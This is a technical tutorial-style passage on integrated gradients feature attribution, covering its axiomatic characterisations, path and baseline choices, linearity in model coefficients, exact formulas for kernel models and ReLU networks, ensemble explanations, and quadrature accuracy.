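Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight-line path by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They noted that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy the same axioms. They compared the two methods on min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They considered it somewhat subjective to prefer one result to the other.

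Both steps were wrong as stated. For the first, Sundararajan and colleagues relied on Friedman's theorem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) pointed out that the theorem's assumptions suit costs but not neural networks. More demand never lowers a total cost, so Friedman considers only functions that never decrease and shares that are never negative. A network's output can decrease as an input increases, so negative scores have to be allowed, and this also allows paths that double back on themselves.

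For example, with the function x1·x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path can go once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The first feature then scores -1 and the second scores 2. These scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the path method also satisfies the other three axioms. But the output never falls when either feature increases, so a score of -1 makes little sense. No average over monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction only, could produce it. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths.

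The second step fails because symmetry preservation says so little. It applies only when two features have equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas noticed that one can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example for inputs between 0 and 1:

γ_i(t) = z_i + (x_i - z_i)·t^((x_i - z_i)²)

Two features that move the same distance have the same exponent, so they change at the same rate. If the distances differ, the path bends. For x1·x2 at the input (1, 0.5) with a zero baseline, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 each. This counterexample shows that symmetry can't be the reason for choosing the straight line, although Lerma and Lucas call it artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification.

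People do use curved paths for other reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that chooses its path from the model's slopes to reduce noise in the scores, and proves that the method preserves symmetry. Because the path depends on the model, the scores are in general not linear in the model.

### Four characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of four sets of conditions leaves integrated gradients as the only possible method:

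1. The method follows a single monotone path, preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance.
2. It satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
3. It satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity.
4. It divides monomials in proportion to their exponents, and its scores for a model are the limit of its scores for the model's Taylor polynomials.

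The first set shows what was missing in 2017. If we measure the first feature in units of 2 and the second in units of 3, the baseline stays at (0, 0) and the input (2, 3) becomes (1, 1). The two features then have equal values at both the baseline and the input. If the path left the diagonal, we could construct a symmetric function that varies only where the path is off the diagonal, and the two features would get different scores for it. The path must therefore stay on the diagonal, which in the original units is the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The curved path above fails because its exponents depend on the units.

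The theorem for the third set concerns methods that assign scores for every real-analytic function on a box and for every input and baseline in the box. (A function is real-analytic if its Taylor series reproduces it near every point, as is true of polynomials and Gaussian kernels.) Such a method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity if and only if it is integrated gradients.

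The proof works by comparing a feature in one model with a different feature in a simpler model. Take x1·x2² at (2, 3) with a zero baseline. Its slope in x1 is x2². The function x2³/3 has the same slope in x2 and involves only that feature, so dummy and completeness give its whole value of 9 to x2, which is 3 per unit of movement. Because the two slopes are equal everywhere, symmetric monotonicity requires x1 to score 3 per unit in the original function too. x1 moves 2 units, so it gets 6, and completeness gives the remaining 12 to x2.

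The same step handles products with higher powers, one exponent at a time. The slope of x1²·x2 in x1 is 2·x1·x2, which is also the slope of x1·x2² in x2. In x1·x2² the second feature scores 12, or 4 per unit, so in x1²·x2 the first feature scores 2 · 4 = 8 and the second gets the remaining 4 of the total of 12. Repeating this gives the scores for every monomial, and linearity extends the result to polynomials. For other analytic functions, there are polynomials whose slopes lie just below and just above the model's slope. By symmetric monotonicity, the model's score lies between the scores of these polynomials, and as the polynomials get closer, both bounds converge to the integrated gradients score.

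Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial or Gaussian kernel is real-analytic, so the theorem covers it directly. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need either non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives.

How persuasive this is depends on the last axiom, symmetric monotonicity, because the Shapley value satisfies the other three. The Shapley value gives x1 a score of 9 in x1·x2², or 4.5 per unit, but gives x2 only 3 per unit in x2³/3, although the slopes are identical. Someone who thinks that two equally necessary features deserve equal shares will see this as a reason to reject symmetric monotonicity, and the theorem provides no argument against doing so. Proportionality is also open to dispute. It is natural when the features are sums of money paid into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it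 looks less sensible for machine learning. They think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and recommend integrated gradients where its distinctive axioms are appropriate.

### A uniqueness theorem for any fixed path

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of a path from the division of the gap along it. They prove that, for a given path, the path integral given earlier is the only division that satisfies their axioms.

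Their theorem uses what they call a coordinate trace, which is a feature's slope multiplied by its speed at each moment along the path. On the straight line in the small model, the trace of x1 is 2·(1 + 4.5t²) = 2 + 9t². The theorem has five axioms. The first two are completeness and linearity. The third gives a score of zero to any feature whose trace is always zero, and the fourth says that scores don't depend on how fast one travels along the path. The fifth says that a feature's score depends only on its own trace, and does so continuously. The theorem also assumes separability: for any trace a feature can have, some model gives the feature that trace and gives all other features a trace of zero.

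For x1 in the small model, the proof uses the separate model x1 + 0.375·x1³, in which x1 has the trace 2 + 9t². This model's output rises from 0 to 5 along the path, and x1 must get all 5 because the model ignores x2. Since x1 has the same trace in the small model, it must get 5 there too.

The argument relies heavily on the condition that only the trace matters. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a rule that used other information would no longer attribute credit feature by feature along a path. That is reasonable if one already accepts that the path is what should be explained. But the Shapley value depends on outputs at points off the straight line, such as (2, 0) and (0, 3), so its supporters have no reason to accept the condition.

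The theorem doesn't specify which path to use, so Zhang and colleagues choose one by a separate principle. They select the flow with the least kinetic energy among those that carry a simple reference distribution, such as random noise, to the distribution of the data. In the ideal case each point then travels in a straight line, so the result is integrated gradients again, with a different baseline for each input. In practice they approximate the flow with a neural network. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared the learned path with a straight line between the same two endpoints. The straight line did slightly better when they deleted pixels in order of their scores, and the learned path did slightly better when they inserted them. The transport paths in their main CIFAR-10 benchmark were only about 2% longer than straight lines, so this comparison is weak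 evidence about strongly curved paths.

### Kinks and jumps

The derivation assumed that the model has a slope at every point of the path. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial or Gaussian kernel always does, but a ReLU network has kinks where the slope changes abruptly. If the path crosses a kink at a single point, the result still holds, because one point doesn't affect the average slope. For example, the levelling-off function above has a kink at x = 1, and its score was still correct.

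Lerma and Lucas proved that completeness holds if the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Common networks satisfy the first condition on bounded inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues had stated weaker conditions, requiring only that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas showed that these are not enough. The Cantor function meets the weaker conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero at almost every point, so its integrated gradients score is 0 and its gap is 1.

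The second condition can fail even for a simple network. The function max(x1, x2) has a kink along the line x1 = x2. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the whole path lies on the kink, so the integrals don't exist. Many programs would return scores anyway, because they set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. With this convention, writing the function as ReLU(x1 - x2) + x2 gives scores of 0 and 1, while writing it as ReLU(x2 - x1) + x1 gives 1 and 0, so the scores violate implementation invariance.

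Lundstrom and Razaviyayn smooth the kinks by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function ln(1 + exp(αu))/α, which gets closer to ReLU as α grows. If almost all of the path avoids the kinks, the smoothed network's scores converge to those of the original. That guarantee doesn't apply to max(x1, x2) on the diagonal, but the smoothed scores are still a sensible 0.5 each for every α.

Near a kink in the function, a small change in the input can also change the scores sharply. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1.01 to x2 at the input (1, 1.01), and to x1 at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be this sensitive, and another class for which it can't.

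Decision trees are a harder case because they have jumps instead of kinks. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so the ordinary formula gives every feature a score of zero. Hentschel's TreeIG (2026) replaces the integral with a sum of jumps. Suppose a tree outputs 0 if x1 is below 1. Otherwise, it outputs 6 if x2 is below 2 and 8 if not. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) reaches x1 = 1 at t = 0.5, where x2 is only 1.5, so the output jumps from 0 to 6. The line reaches x2 = 2 at t = 2/3, and the output jumps from 6 to 8. TreeIG assigns each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses, so x1 scores 6 and x2 scores 2.

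The original formula would give the same sum of jumps if each jump were a very steep ramp. On the ramp at x1 = 1, only the slope in x1 is non-zero, and its integral is the full height of the ramp, however narrow the ramp is. Completeness holds because the jumps along the line add up to the total change in the output. The rule is ambiguous only when the line crosses the thresholds of two features at the same point. If the threshold for x2 were 1.5 instead of 2, the output would jump from 0 to 8 at t = 0.5, and the line alone would not determine how to divide the 8.

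## Why are the scores linear in the model's coefficients, and when are they not?

Integrated gradients differentiates the model, averages the derivative along a line and multiplies the average by a distance. All three operations pass straight through a weighted sum. Take two models f and g and two numbers a and b. At every point,

∂_i(a·f + b·g) = a·∂_i f + b·∂_i g,

because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and constant factors come out. Integrals obey the same rule. Integrating both sides along the line from z to x and multiplying by x_i - z_i gives

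IG_i(a·f + b·g) = a·IG_i(f) + b·IG_i(g).

This is the linearity axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues wanted so that attributions would preserve any linearity inside the network. The proof never uses the fact that the path is straight, only that f, g and their combination all share it. Any fixed path would do, even one that doubles back on itself. The proof does assume that the integrals exist for f and g separately. (On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) they exist for neither max(x1, x2) nor min(x1, x2), although the sum of the two functions is just x1 + x2.)

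The second step applies this to a model that is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, h = α_1·b_1 + ... + α_m·b_m. Splitting off one term at a time gives

IG_i(h) = α_1·IG_i(b_1) + α_2·IG_i(b_2) + ... + α_m·IG_i(b_m).

The numbers IG_i(b_j) depend on the input, the baseline and the basis functions, but not on the coefficients. So each score is a sum of the coefficients weighted by these numbers, even if the model is nonlinear in its features.

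### The attribution matrix

Collect these numbers in a table Φ with one row per feature and one column per basis function, and write the scores as a list φ and the coefficients as a list α. The whole calculation is then

φ = Φα.

The score of feature i is the sum of the entries in row i, each multiplied by the coefficient of its column. The entry Φ_ij is the score that feature i would get if the model consisted of b_j alone, with a coefficient of 1. It is also how much feature i's score rises when α_j rises by 1.

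By completeness, column j adds up to b_j(x) - b_j(z), the change in that basis function from the baseline to the input. A constant basis function has a slope of zero everywhere, so its column contains only zeros and the model's intercept never affects the scores.

The small model has three basis functions: x1, x2 and x1·x2². With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), the whole value of x1, which is 2, goes to the first feature, and the whole value of x2, which is 3, goes to the second. The product x1·x2² splits as before, with 6 going to the first feature and 12 to the second.

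| | x1 | x2 | x1·x2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Change in the basis function | 2 | 3 | 18 |

With w = (1, -1, 0.5), the scores are

- feature 1: 2·1 + 0·(-1) + 6·0.5 = 5;
- feature 2: 0·1 + 3·(-1) + 12·0.5 = 3.

Now suppose that new data changes w3. The table stays the same, so no new integration is needed. If w3 becomes 1, the scores are 2 + 6 = 8 and -3 + 12 = 9, which add up to the new gap of 17. If w3 falls to 0.25 instead, the scores are 3.5 and 0, and for any smaller w3 the second feature's score is negative.

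A different input needs a new table because the scores are not linear in the features. At (4, 6), twice the original input, the three columns are (4, 0), (0, 6) and (48, 96), and the scores with the original coefficients are 28 and 42.

### The formula for kernel ridge regression

In kernel ridge regression the basis functions are the similarities k(x, r_j) to the reference points. Substituting the model into the definition of integrated gradients, with γ(t) = z + t·(x - z) as before, gives

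IG_i = (x_i - z_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂_i [α_1·k(γ(t), r_1) + ... + α_R·k(γ(t), r_R)] dt.

Here ∂_i differentiates the kernel in feature i of its first argument, the moving point, and the reference points stay put. The coefficients don't depend on t, so they come out of the integral:

IG_i = α_1·Φ_i1 + ... + α_R·Φ_iR, where Φ_ij = (x_i - z_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂_i k(γ(t), r_j) dt.

This is the formula in *Partial Order in Chaos*, which requires the kernel to have continuous partial derivatives. (The last step of the printed version has α_i where it should have α_j.) Each entry is the path integral of one kernel function's derivative. It measures how much the movement in feature i raised or lowered the similarity to reference point j on the way from the baseline to the input. For the Gaussian kernel, the derivative at a point u is

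∂_i k(u, r_j) = -(u_i - r_ji)/σ² · k(u, r_j),

where r_ji is feature i of reference point j. If feature i moves towards r_ji the whole way, the entry is positive, and if it moves away the whole way, the entry is negative.

The polynomial kernel (1 + x·r)² gives a whole-number example, with reference points r_1 = (1, 1) and r_2 = (1, -1) and the usual input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The similarity to r_1 is (1 + x1 + x2)². Its slope in either feature is 2·(1 + x1 + x2), which is 2·(1 + 5t) along the line from baseline to input and averages 7. Multiplying by the distances moved, 2 and 3, gives the column (14, 21). The similarity to r_2 is (1 + x1 - x2)². Its slope in x1 is 2·(1 - t) along the line, which averages 1, and its slope in x2 averages -1, so the column is (2, -3). If fitting produced the coefficients α = (1, 2), the scores would be 1·14 + 2·2 = 18 and 1·21 + 2·(-3) = 15. They sum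 to 33, which is the difference between the model's outputs at the input (36) and the baseline (3), as completeness requires.

With d features and R reference points, Φ is a d × R matrix. Its integrals must be computed, exactly or numerically, once for each pair of input and baseline. The fitted coefficients are (K + λRI)⁻¹y, so the scores are Φ(K + λRI)⁻¹y. For a fixed λ, the scores are therefore also linear in the observed training outputs y.

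### The basis functions have to stay fixed

A general kernel model may use any number of reference points, placed anywhere. *Partial Order in Chaos* fixes the reference points in advance, for simplicity, and lets only their coefficients vary. Moving a reference point changes a basis function, so that function's column of Φ has to be recomputed.

The scores are not linear in the width of a Gaussian kernel, for the same reason. If a model has one feature, a single reference point at 1 and a coefficient of 1, the feature's score for the input 1 and the baseline 0 is the full difference between the model's outputs at those two points, 1 - exp(-1/(2σ²)). This is about 0.39 for σ = 1 and about 0.12 for σ = 2, so doubling the width cuts the score by more than two thirds. In practice, the modeller usually chooses the width first by testing several values on held-out data. Once the width is fixed,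 the scores are linear in the coefficients.

We can still combine two kernel models with different widths, because linearity in the model holds for any f and g. We place the two attribution matrices side by side and the two lists of coefficients end to end.

When a neural network's output is a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, the scores are linear in the output layer's weights but generally not in the hidden layers' weights. For example, the network h(x) = a·ReLU(v·x - 1) has one hidden unit, and its score for x = 2 against a baseline of x = 0 is a·ReLU(2v - 1). Doubling the output weight a doubles the score, but doubling the hidden weight v from 1 to 2 triples it, from a to 3a. If one freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the output layer, the last hidden layer's outputs act as fixed basis functions, so the scores are linear in all the weights being trained.

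### The baseline and the path must not depend on the model

The linearity proof integrated f, g and their combination along the same path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* deliberately drops this condition by letting the path depend on the model's slopes. Its method starts at the baseline and, at each step, moves only the features whose slopes are currently smallest in absolute value. A feature stops moving once it reaches its input value. For images, each step moves about a tenth of the pixels. This is meant to avoid regions where irrelevant pixels have steep slopes.

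In the small model, the slopes at the baseline are w1 = 1 and w2 = -1, which tie in absolute value. Changing w2 slightly breaks the tie, and the scores jump:

| w2 | Feature that moves first | Guided scores | Straight-line scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.9 | x2 | 11 and -2.7 | 5 and 3.3 |
| -1.1 | x1 | 2 and 5.7 | 5 and 2.7 |

The two models differ only by 0.2·x2, which doesn't involve the first feature. A linear method that ignores unused features would therefore give the first feature the same score in both, but the guided path gives it 11 in one and 2 in the other. The method therefore lacks additivity, which here means linearity for sums of models. *Guided Integrated Gradients* proves completeness and several other axioms for the method but leaves additivity for further study.

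The reason for accepting the loss is that the guided scores sometimes match human annotations better than ordinary integrated gradients do. On ImageNet photographs classified by the Inception network, their match with the annotated objects averaged 0.712, against 0.655 for the ordinary method, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On retinal images they did much worse, 0.619 against 0.833, until the researchers forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points, which raised the figure to 0.863.

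In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) build both the path and the baseline from the model. They choose a reference example from another class and use gradient descent to change the input step by step, so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. The steps form the path, and the point where they stop is the baseline. In their comparison on ImageNet, the resulting scores matched annotated objects better than those from ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline (0.805 against 0.536). They prove completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but don't claim linearity.

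When the baseline depends on the model, even the sum of the scores can fail to be linear in the model. Suppose the baseline is always the training example with the lowest output, and the training examples are (0, 4), (4, 0) and (1, 1). For f = x1 the baseline is (0, 4), for g = x2 it is (4, 0), and for f + g it is (1, 1). At the input (5, 5), the gaps between the output and the baseline output are 5 for f and 5 for g, but 10 - 2 = 8 for f + g. A complete method's scores must sum to the gap, so no complete method could make these scores linear. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the baseline's output is near zero, which can introduce a similar dependence if the user looks for a new baseline whenever the model changes.

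The path can depend on the input without making the scores nonlinear in the model. Blur IG, for example, follows a path of gradually sharper versions of the image being explained. This path is the same for every model given that image, so the scores remain linear in the model. Scores averaged over a fixed sample of baselines are also linear in the model.

### The output has to be a plain weighted sum

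Many classifiers compute a weighted sum h, called the logit, and convert it into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(-h)). The logit is linear in the coefficients of this sum, but the probability is not. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for classifiers on the logit or a similar score computed before the conversion, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues define them for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1.

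This choice can change the signs of the scores as well as their scale. If we treat the small model's output as a logit, the probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.9997 at the input. The scores are 5 and 3 for the logit, but approximately 0.54 and -0.04 for the probability. The second score becomes negative because the logistic function is steepest where the logit is near zero, which is early in the path, and raising x2 lowers the logit there. By the time the logit's slope in x2 is large and positive, the probability is close to 1 and hardly changes.

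Doubling all the coefficients doubles the scores for the logit. It can't double the scores for the probability, because the doubled scores would add up to about 1, and the probability can rise by at most 0.5 from its baseline.

Explaining the logit keeps the mathematics simple, but people may want a different quantity explained. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019), Merrill, Ward and colleagues, writing for a company that works on loan underwriting, argue that a lender who approves a fixed share of applications needs an explanation of an applicant's rank among all applicants rather than of the raw model output. They convert outputs into ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the distribution of the model's outputs. The curve is non-linear and shifts when the coefficients change, so the scores for the rank are not linear in the coefficients.

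The scores are still linear in the model after these conversions, as long as the converted outputs are the ones added together. For example, if two classifiers' probabilities are averaged, the scores for the averaged probability are the averages of the scores for the two probabilities. They generally differ from the averages of the scores for the logits.

### Signs matter

Linearity also holds only for the signed scores. Take two versions of the small model, one with w3 = 0 and one with w3 = 0.5:

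| | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w3 = 0 | 2 | -3 |
| w3 = 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Average model, w3 = 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it. If we drop the signs, feature 2 has an importance of 3 in both models but zero in the average model. Ranks based on absolute scores don't average correctly either. Feature 2 ranks first in one model and feature 1 in the other, so their average ranks are tied, but feature 1 is clearly ahead in the average model. Any global importance measure that averages absolute scores over many inputs has the same problem.

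*Partial Order in Chaos* avoids this problem when comparing two features, provided that neither score changes sign across the models under consideration. Each absolute value is then the score itself if the score is positive, or minus the score if it is negative, so the difference between the two absolute scores is linear in the coefficients.

### Averaging models and averaging explanations

Modellers often train several models on the same problem, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and average the predictions. To explain the ensemble, they can compute the scores of the average model, or compute each model's scores and average those. With integrated gradients, both methods give the same result. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) proves this in three lines by taking the average outside the derivative and then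 outside the integral. The proof also works for a weighted average.

If the members are kernel ridge models with the same kernel and reference points, averaging their coefficients and multiplying by Φ once is enough. An average can hide disagreement between members. In the table above, the second feature scores zero in the average model because its scores in the two members are 3 and -3.

The equality fails for importance measures based on prediction error. For example, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) refits the model without a feature and records how much the expected loss rises. With squared error, the loss of an ensemble that averages its members' predictions need not equal the average of their losses. Suppose the true value is 2, one model predicts 1 and another predicts 3. Each has a squared error of 1, but their average prediction is 2, which has no error. If both models predict 0 when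 refitted without the feature, they and their average all have a squared error of 4. The feature's importance is then 4 - 1 = 3 in each model and 4 - 0 = 4 in the ensemble.

For such measures, one has to choose between explaining the ensemble and averaging its members' importances. Paillard and colleagues recommend explaining the ensemble. They want to learn which features matter in the process that generated the data, so a model's prediction error distorts the importances. For a convex loss such as squared error, the ensemble's expected loss is never greater than the average expected loss of its members. Averaging the members' importances reduces random variation but doesn't remove the distortion caused by the members' prediction errors.

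They tested the two strategies with random forests and neural networks on three synthetic problems, where they could compare the results with importances estimated from very large samples. Explaining the ensemble was consistently more accurate for LOCO and for SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to a model's loss. They also used data on 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients. Earlier research had shown that ten of the genes drive the differences between subtypes, and the researchers had shuffled the other 40 across patients to make them uninformative. Ranking the genes by their LOCO importance in the ensemble recovered the ten known genes sooner than averaging the importances from ten separate models.

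The choice between the two strategies can matter little in practice even when the measure is non-linear. Permutation importance also depends on the loss, but in the same synthetic tests the two strategies were almost equally accurate, even though the ensembles predicted much better than their members. Paillard and colleagues' explanation is that permutation importance subtracts two losses of the same model, one with the feature intact and one with its values shuffled, so the largest part of the model's error cancels. LOCO compares two separately fitted models, whose errors don't cancel in this way.

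## When is quadrature needed, and how accurate is it?

Every entry of the attribution matrix Φ is an integral along the line from the baseline to the input. Quadrature approximates an integral by a weighted sum of the integrand's values at chosen points. Quadrature isn't needed for the two most common kernels in kernel ridge regression, because their integrals have exact formulas.

### Dot-product kernels

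The polynomial kernel (1 + x·r)^p depends on x only through the dot product x·r. Write any kernel of this kind as g(x·r), where g is a smooth function of one variable, and let v = x - z be the movement from the baseline to the input. The kernel's slope in feature i at a point u is r_i·g'(u·r). Along the line, the dot product moves from z·r to x·r at the constant speed v·r, so the entry for feature i and reference point r is

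Φ_i = v_i·r_i · ∫₀¹ g'(z·r + t·(v·r)) dt.

By the chain rule, the integrand is the rate of change of g(z·r + t·(v·r)) in t, divided by v·r. The integral is therefore the total change in g divided by v·r, and

Φ_i = [v_i·r_i / (v·r)] · (g(x·r) - g(z·r)).

The formula divides the change in similarity among the features in proportion to v_i·r_i. For example, with the kernel (1 + x·r)², the reference point (1, 1), the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the similarity rises from 1 to 36, a change of 35. The first feature gets 2/5 of this change, which is 14, and the second gets 3/5, which is 21. Direct integration gave the same scores earlier.

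If v·r = 0, the formula divides by zero, but the integral is still easy. The dot product never changes along the line, so g' is constant and

Φ_i = v_i·r_i·g'(z·r).

For example, with the reference point (3, -2), v·r = 6 - 6 = 0. The similarity is 1 along the whole line because movement in the first feature raises it exactly as fast as movement in the second lowers it, yet the entries are 12 and -12.

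A value of v·r close to zero is more awkward, because the computer loses digits when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the result by a small one. For the polynomial kernel, algebra removes the division. With p = 2, the ratio of the change in g to v·r is 2 + x·r + z·r.

The derivation works for any function of a single weighted sum of the features. In a logistic regression with weights w_i, for instance, integrated gradients divides the change in probability in proportion to v_i·w_i. It also works for sines and cosines. Butler and colleagues use it for a Gaussian process model that replaces the kernel with functions sin(ω·x) and cos(ω·x), where the frequency vectors ω are random draws. This makes large data sets manageable. The entry for sin(ω·x) is

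Φ_i = [v_i·ω_i / (v·ω)] · (sin(ω·x) - sin(ω·z)),

and the cosine entry has the same form. (Anyone who copies their formula should check the order, because the sine and cosine entries appear to have changed places in print.)

### The Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel exp(-‖x - r‖²/(2σ²)) depends on a distance, so it needs a different argument. Let L = ‖v‖ be the length of the path, and let q be the point closest to r on the infinite line through z and x. The line reaches q at

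t = τ, where τ = v·(r - z)/L².

This τ can be below 0 or above 1, in which case q lies beyond one end of the path. Write D for the distance from r to q. By Pythagoras, or equivalently by completing the square in t,

‖γ(t) - r‖² = L²·(t - τ)² + D².

Along the path, the kernel is therefore a constant, exp(-D²/(2σ²)), times a one-dimensional bell curve in t centred on τ. Its slope in feature i is -(γ_i(t) - r_i)/σ² times the kernel, and the difference in brackets splits into two parts:

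γ_i(t) - r_i = (q_i - r_i) + v_i·(t - τ).

The second part gives an integral of (t - τ) times a bell curve, which has an elementary antiderivative. The first gives the integral of the bell curve alone, for which we need the error function, erf(u) = (2/√π)·∫₀ᵘ exp(-s²) ds. Numerical libraries compute it to full precision. The result is

Φ_i = (v_i²/L²)·(k(x, r) - k(z, r)) + [v_i·(r_i - q_i)/σ²]·J,

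where J is the average similarity to r along the path:

J = exp(-D²/(2σ²)) · (σ/L)·√(π/2) · [erf(L(1 - τ)/(σ√2)) + erf(Lτ/(σ√2))].

The first term gives each feature a share of the change in similarity proportional to the square of the distance it moves. The second term moves credit between features. It sums to zero over the features because the direction from q to r is perpendicular to the path.

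For the usual input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), with a reference point at (2, 0) and σ = 2, the similarity falls from 0.607 at the baseline to 0.325 at the input, a change of -0.282. The first term splits this change between the features in the ratio 4 to 9, into -0.087 and -0.195. The second term adds 0.412 to the first feature's entry and subtracts it from the second feature's, so the entries are 0.325 and -0.607. The entries have opposite signs since the first feature moves from 0 to the reference point's value of 2, while the second moves away from the reference point's value of 0.

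Butler and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for the version of this kernel in which each feature has its own width. The formula above also applies to that version after dividing every feature by its width and setting σ = 1. They report that their exact expressions for Gaussian processes are more accurate and take less computation than the commonly used approximations.

### ReLU networks

A network that combines weighted sums with ReLU functions is piecewise linear, so its slopes along any line change only where a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use this to compute integrated gradients exactly. Their algorithm finds all the switching points on the line, computes only one gradient per piece, multiplies it by the distance each feature moves within that piece, and adds up the results.

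If the input to a ReLU changes linearly from Q to R along the line, the ReLU switches where the input crosses zero, at the fraction -Q/(R - Q) of the way, provided this lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm cuts the line at these points for one layer, then repeats the step within each piece for the next layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the cutting with an invented loan model, which also makes a good example for attribution. One of its outputs is an approval score,

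ReLU(3 - 1.7·age + income),

with income in thousands of dollars. Suppose the baseline is a 20-year-old who earns 30 and the input is a 30-year-old who earns 50. The number inside the ReLU rises from -1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. Before that point both slopes are zero, and after it they are -1.7 and 1. Age therefore scores 10 · (-1.7) · 2/3 = -11.33, and income scores 20 · 1 · 2/3 = 13.33. The total is 2, which is the rise in the approval score.

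The number of pieces can grow quickly with depth, and is at most of order d^l for l ReLU layers of d units each. But most units never switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. The method also handles max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers. A final softmax or logistic function is not piecewise linear, so the exact method applies to the network's output before that step.

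### Where numerical integration is unavoidable

Polynomials don't need quadrature either, because one can expand them around the baseline. Quadrature is needed for models whose slopes have no convenient antiderivative along a line, such as many smooth neural networks (including transformers) and some kernels. For example, Matérn kernels, a common family in Gaussian process regression, typically contain the exponential of a distance instead of a squared distance. Along a line, this becomes the exponential of a square root, and the integral is generally not elementary.

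Converting the output from a logit to a probability can also leave the scores without a closed form. The small model's logit scores, 5 and 3, don't require numerical integration, but its probability scores, about 0.54 and -0.04, do. Along the path the logit is -t + 9t³, and the integrand for each probability score is a polynomial times the derivative of the logistic function at that logit.

### Five rules and their errors

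Let f(t) be the integrand for one feature, meaning its slope at time t multiplied by the distance it moves. With n equal steps, the simplest rules are the following:

- The left Riemann sum averages f over the starting points of the steps, 0, 1/n, ..., (n - 1)/n.
- The right Riemann sum averages f over their end points, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1.
- The midpoint rule averages f over their middles.
- The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring values of f by straight lines and takes the area underneath, which is the average of the left and right sums.

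The fifth rule, Gauss–Legendre, does not require equally spaced points. It sets both the n points and their weights so that the result is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2n - 1. For n = 2, the points are t = 0.211 and t = 0.789, each with a weight of 1/2. Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, offers all five rules in its *Integrated Gradients* routine.

The left and right sums treat f as constant over each step. If f is smooth, their error is about (f(1) - f(0))/(2n), so ten times as many steps give about a tenth of the error. The midpoint and trapezoid rules are exact if f is a straight line. Their error comes only from the curvature of f and shrinks in proportion to 1/n², so ten times as many steps give about a hundredth of the error. If M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of f, the midpoint error is at most M/(24n²) and the trapezoid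 error is at most M/(12n²).

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on simulated and real social networks, states the midpoint bound but requires only that the model's second derivative be bounded. The third derivative must be bounded, because the bound uses the second derivative of f, and f is already a first derivative of the model.

For the product x1·x2² on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope in x1 is 9t² and the slope in x2 is 12t². Multiplying these slopes by the distances 2 and 3 gives the integrands 18t² and 36t², whose exact integrals are 6 and 12. The table compares the rules on this product and on the loan model.

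| Rule with n = 10 | x1·x2² (exact: 6 and 12) | Loan score (exact: -11.33 and 13.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Left Riemann | 5.13 and 10.26 | -10.20 and 12.00 |
| Right Riemann | 6.93 and 13.86 | -11.90 and 14.00 |
| Midpoint | 5.985 and 11.97 | -11.90 and 14.00 |
| Trapezoid | 6.03 and 12.06 | -11.05 and 13.00 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 6 and 12 | -11.01 and 12.96 |

For the product, the right sum is more than 15% too high, and the trapezoid rule is 0.5% too high. To get within 5%, the right sum needs 31 steps and the trapezoid rule four. Gauss–Legendre quadrature needs only two points to be exact because the integrands are polynomials of degree 2.

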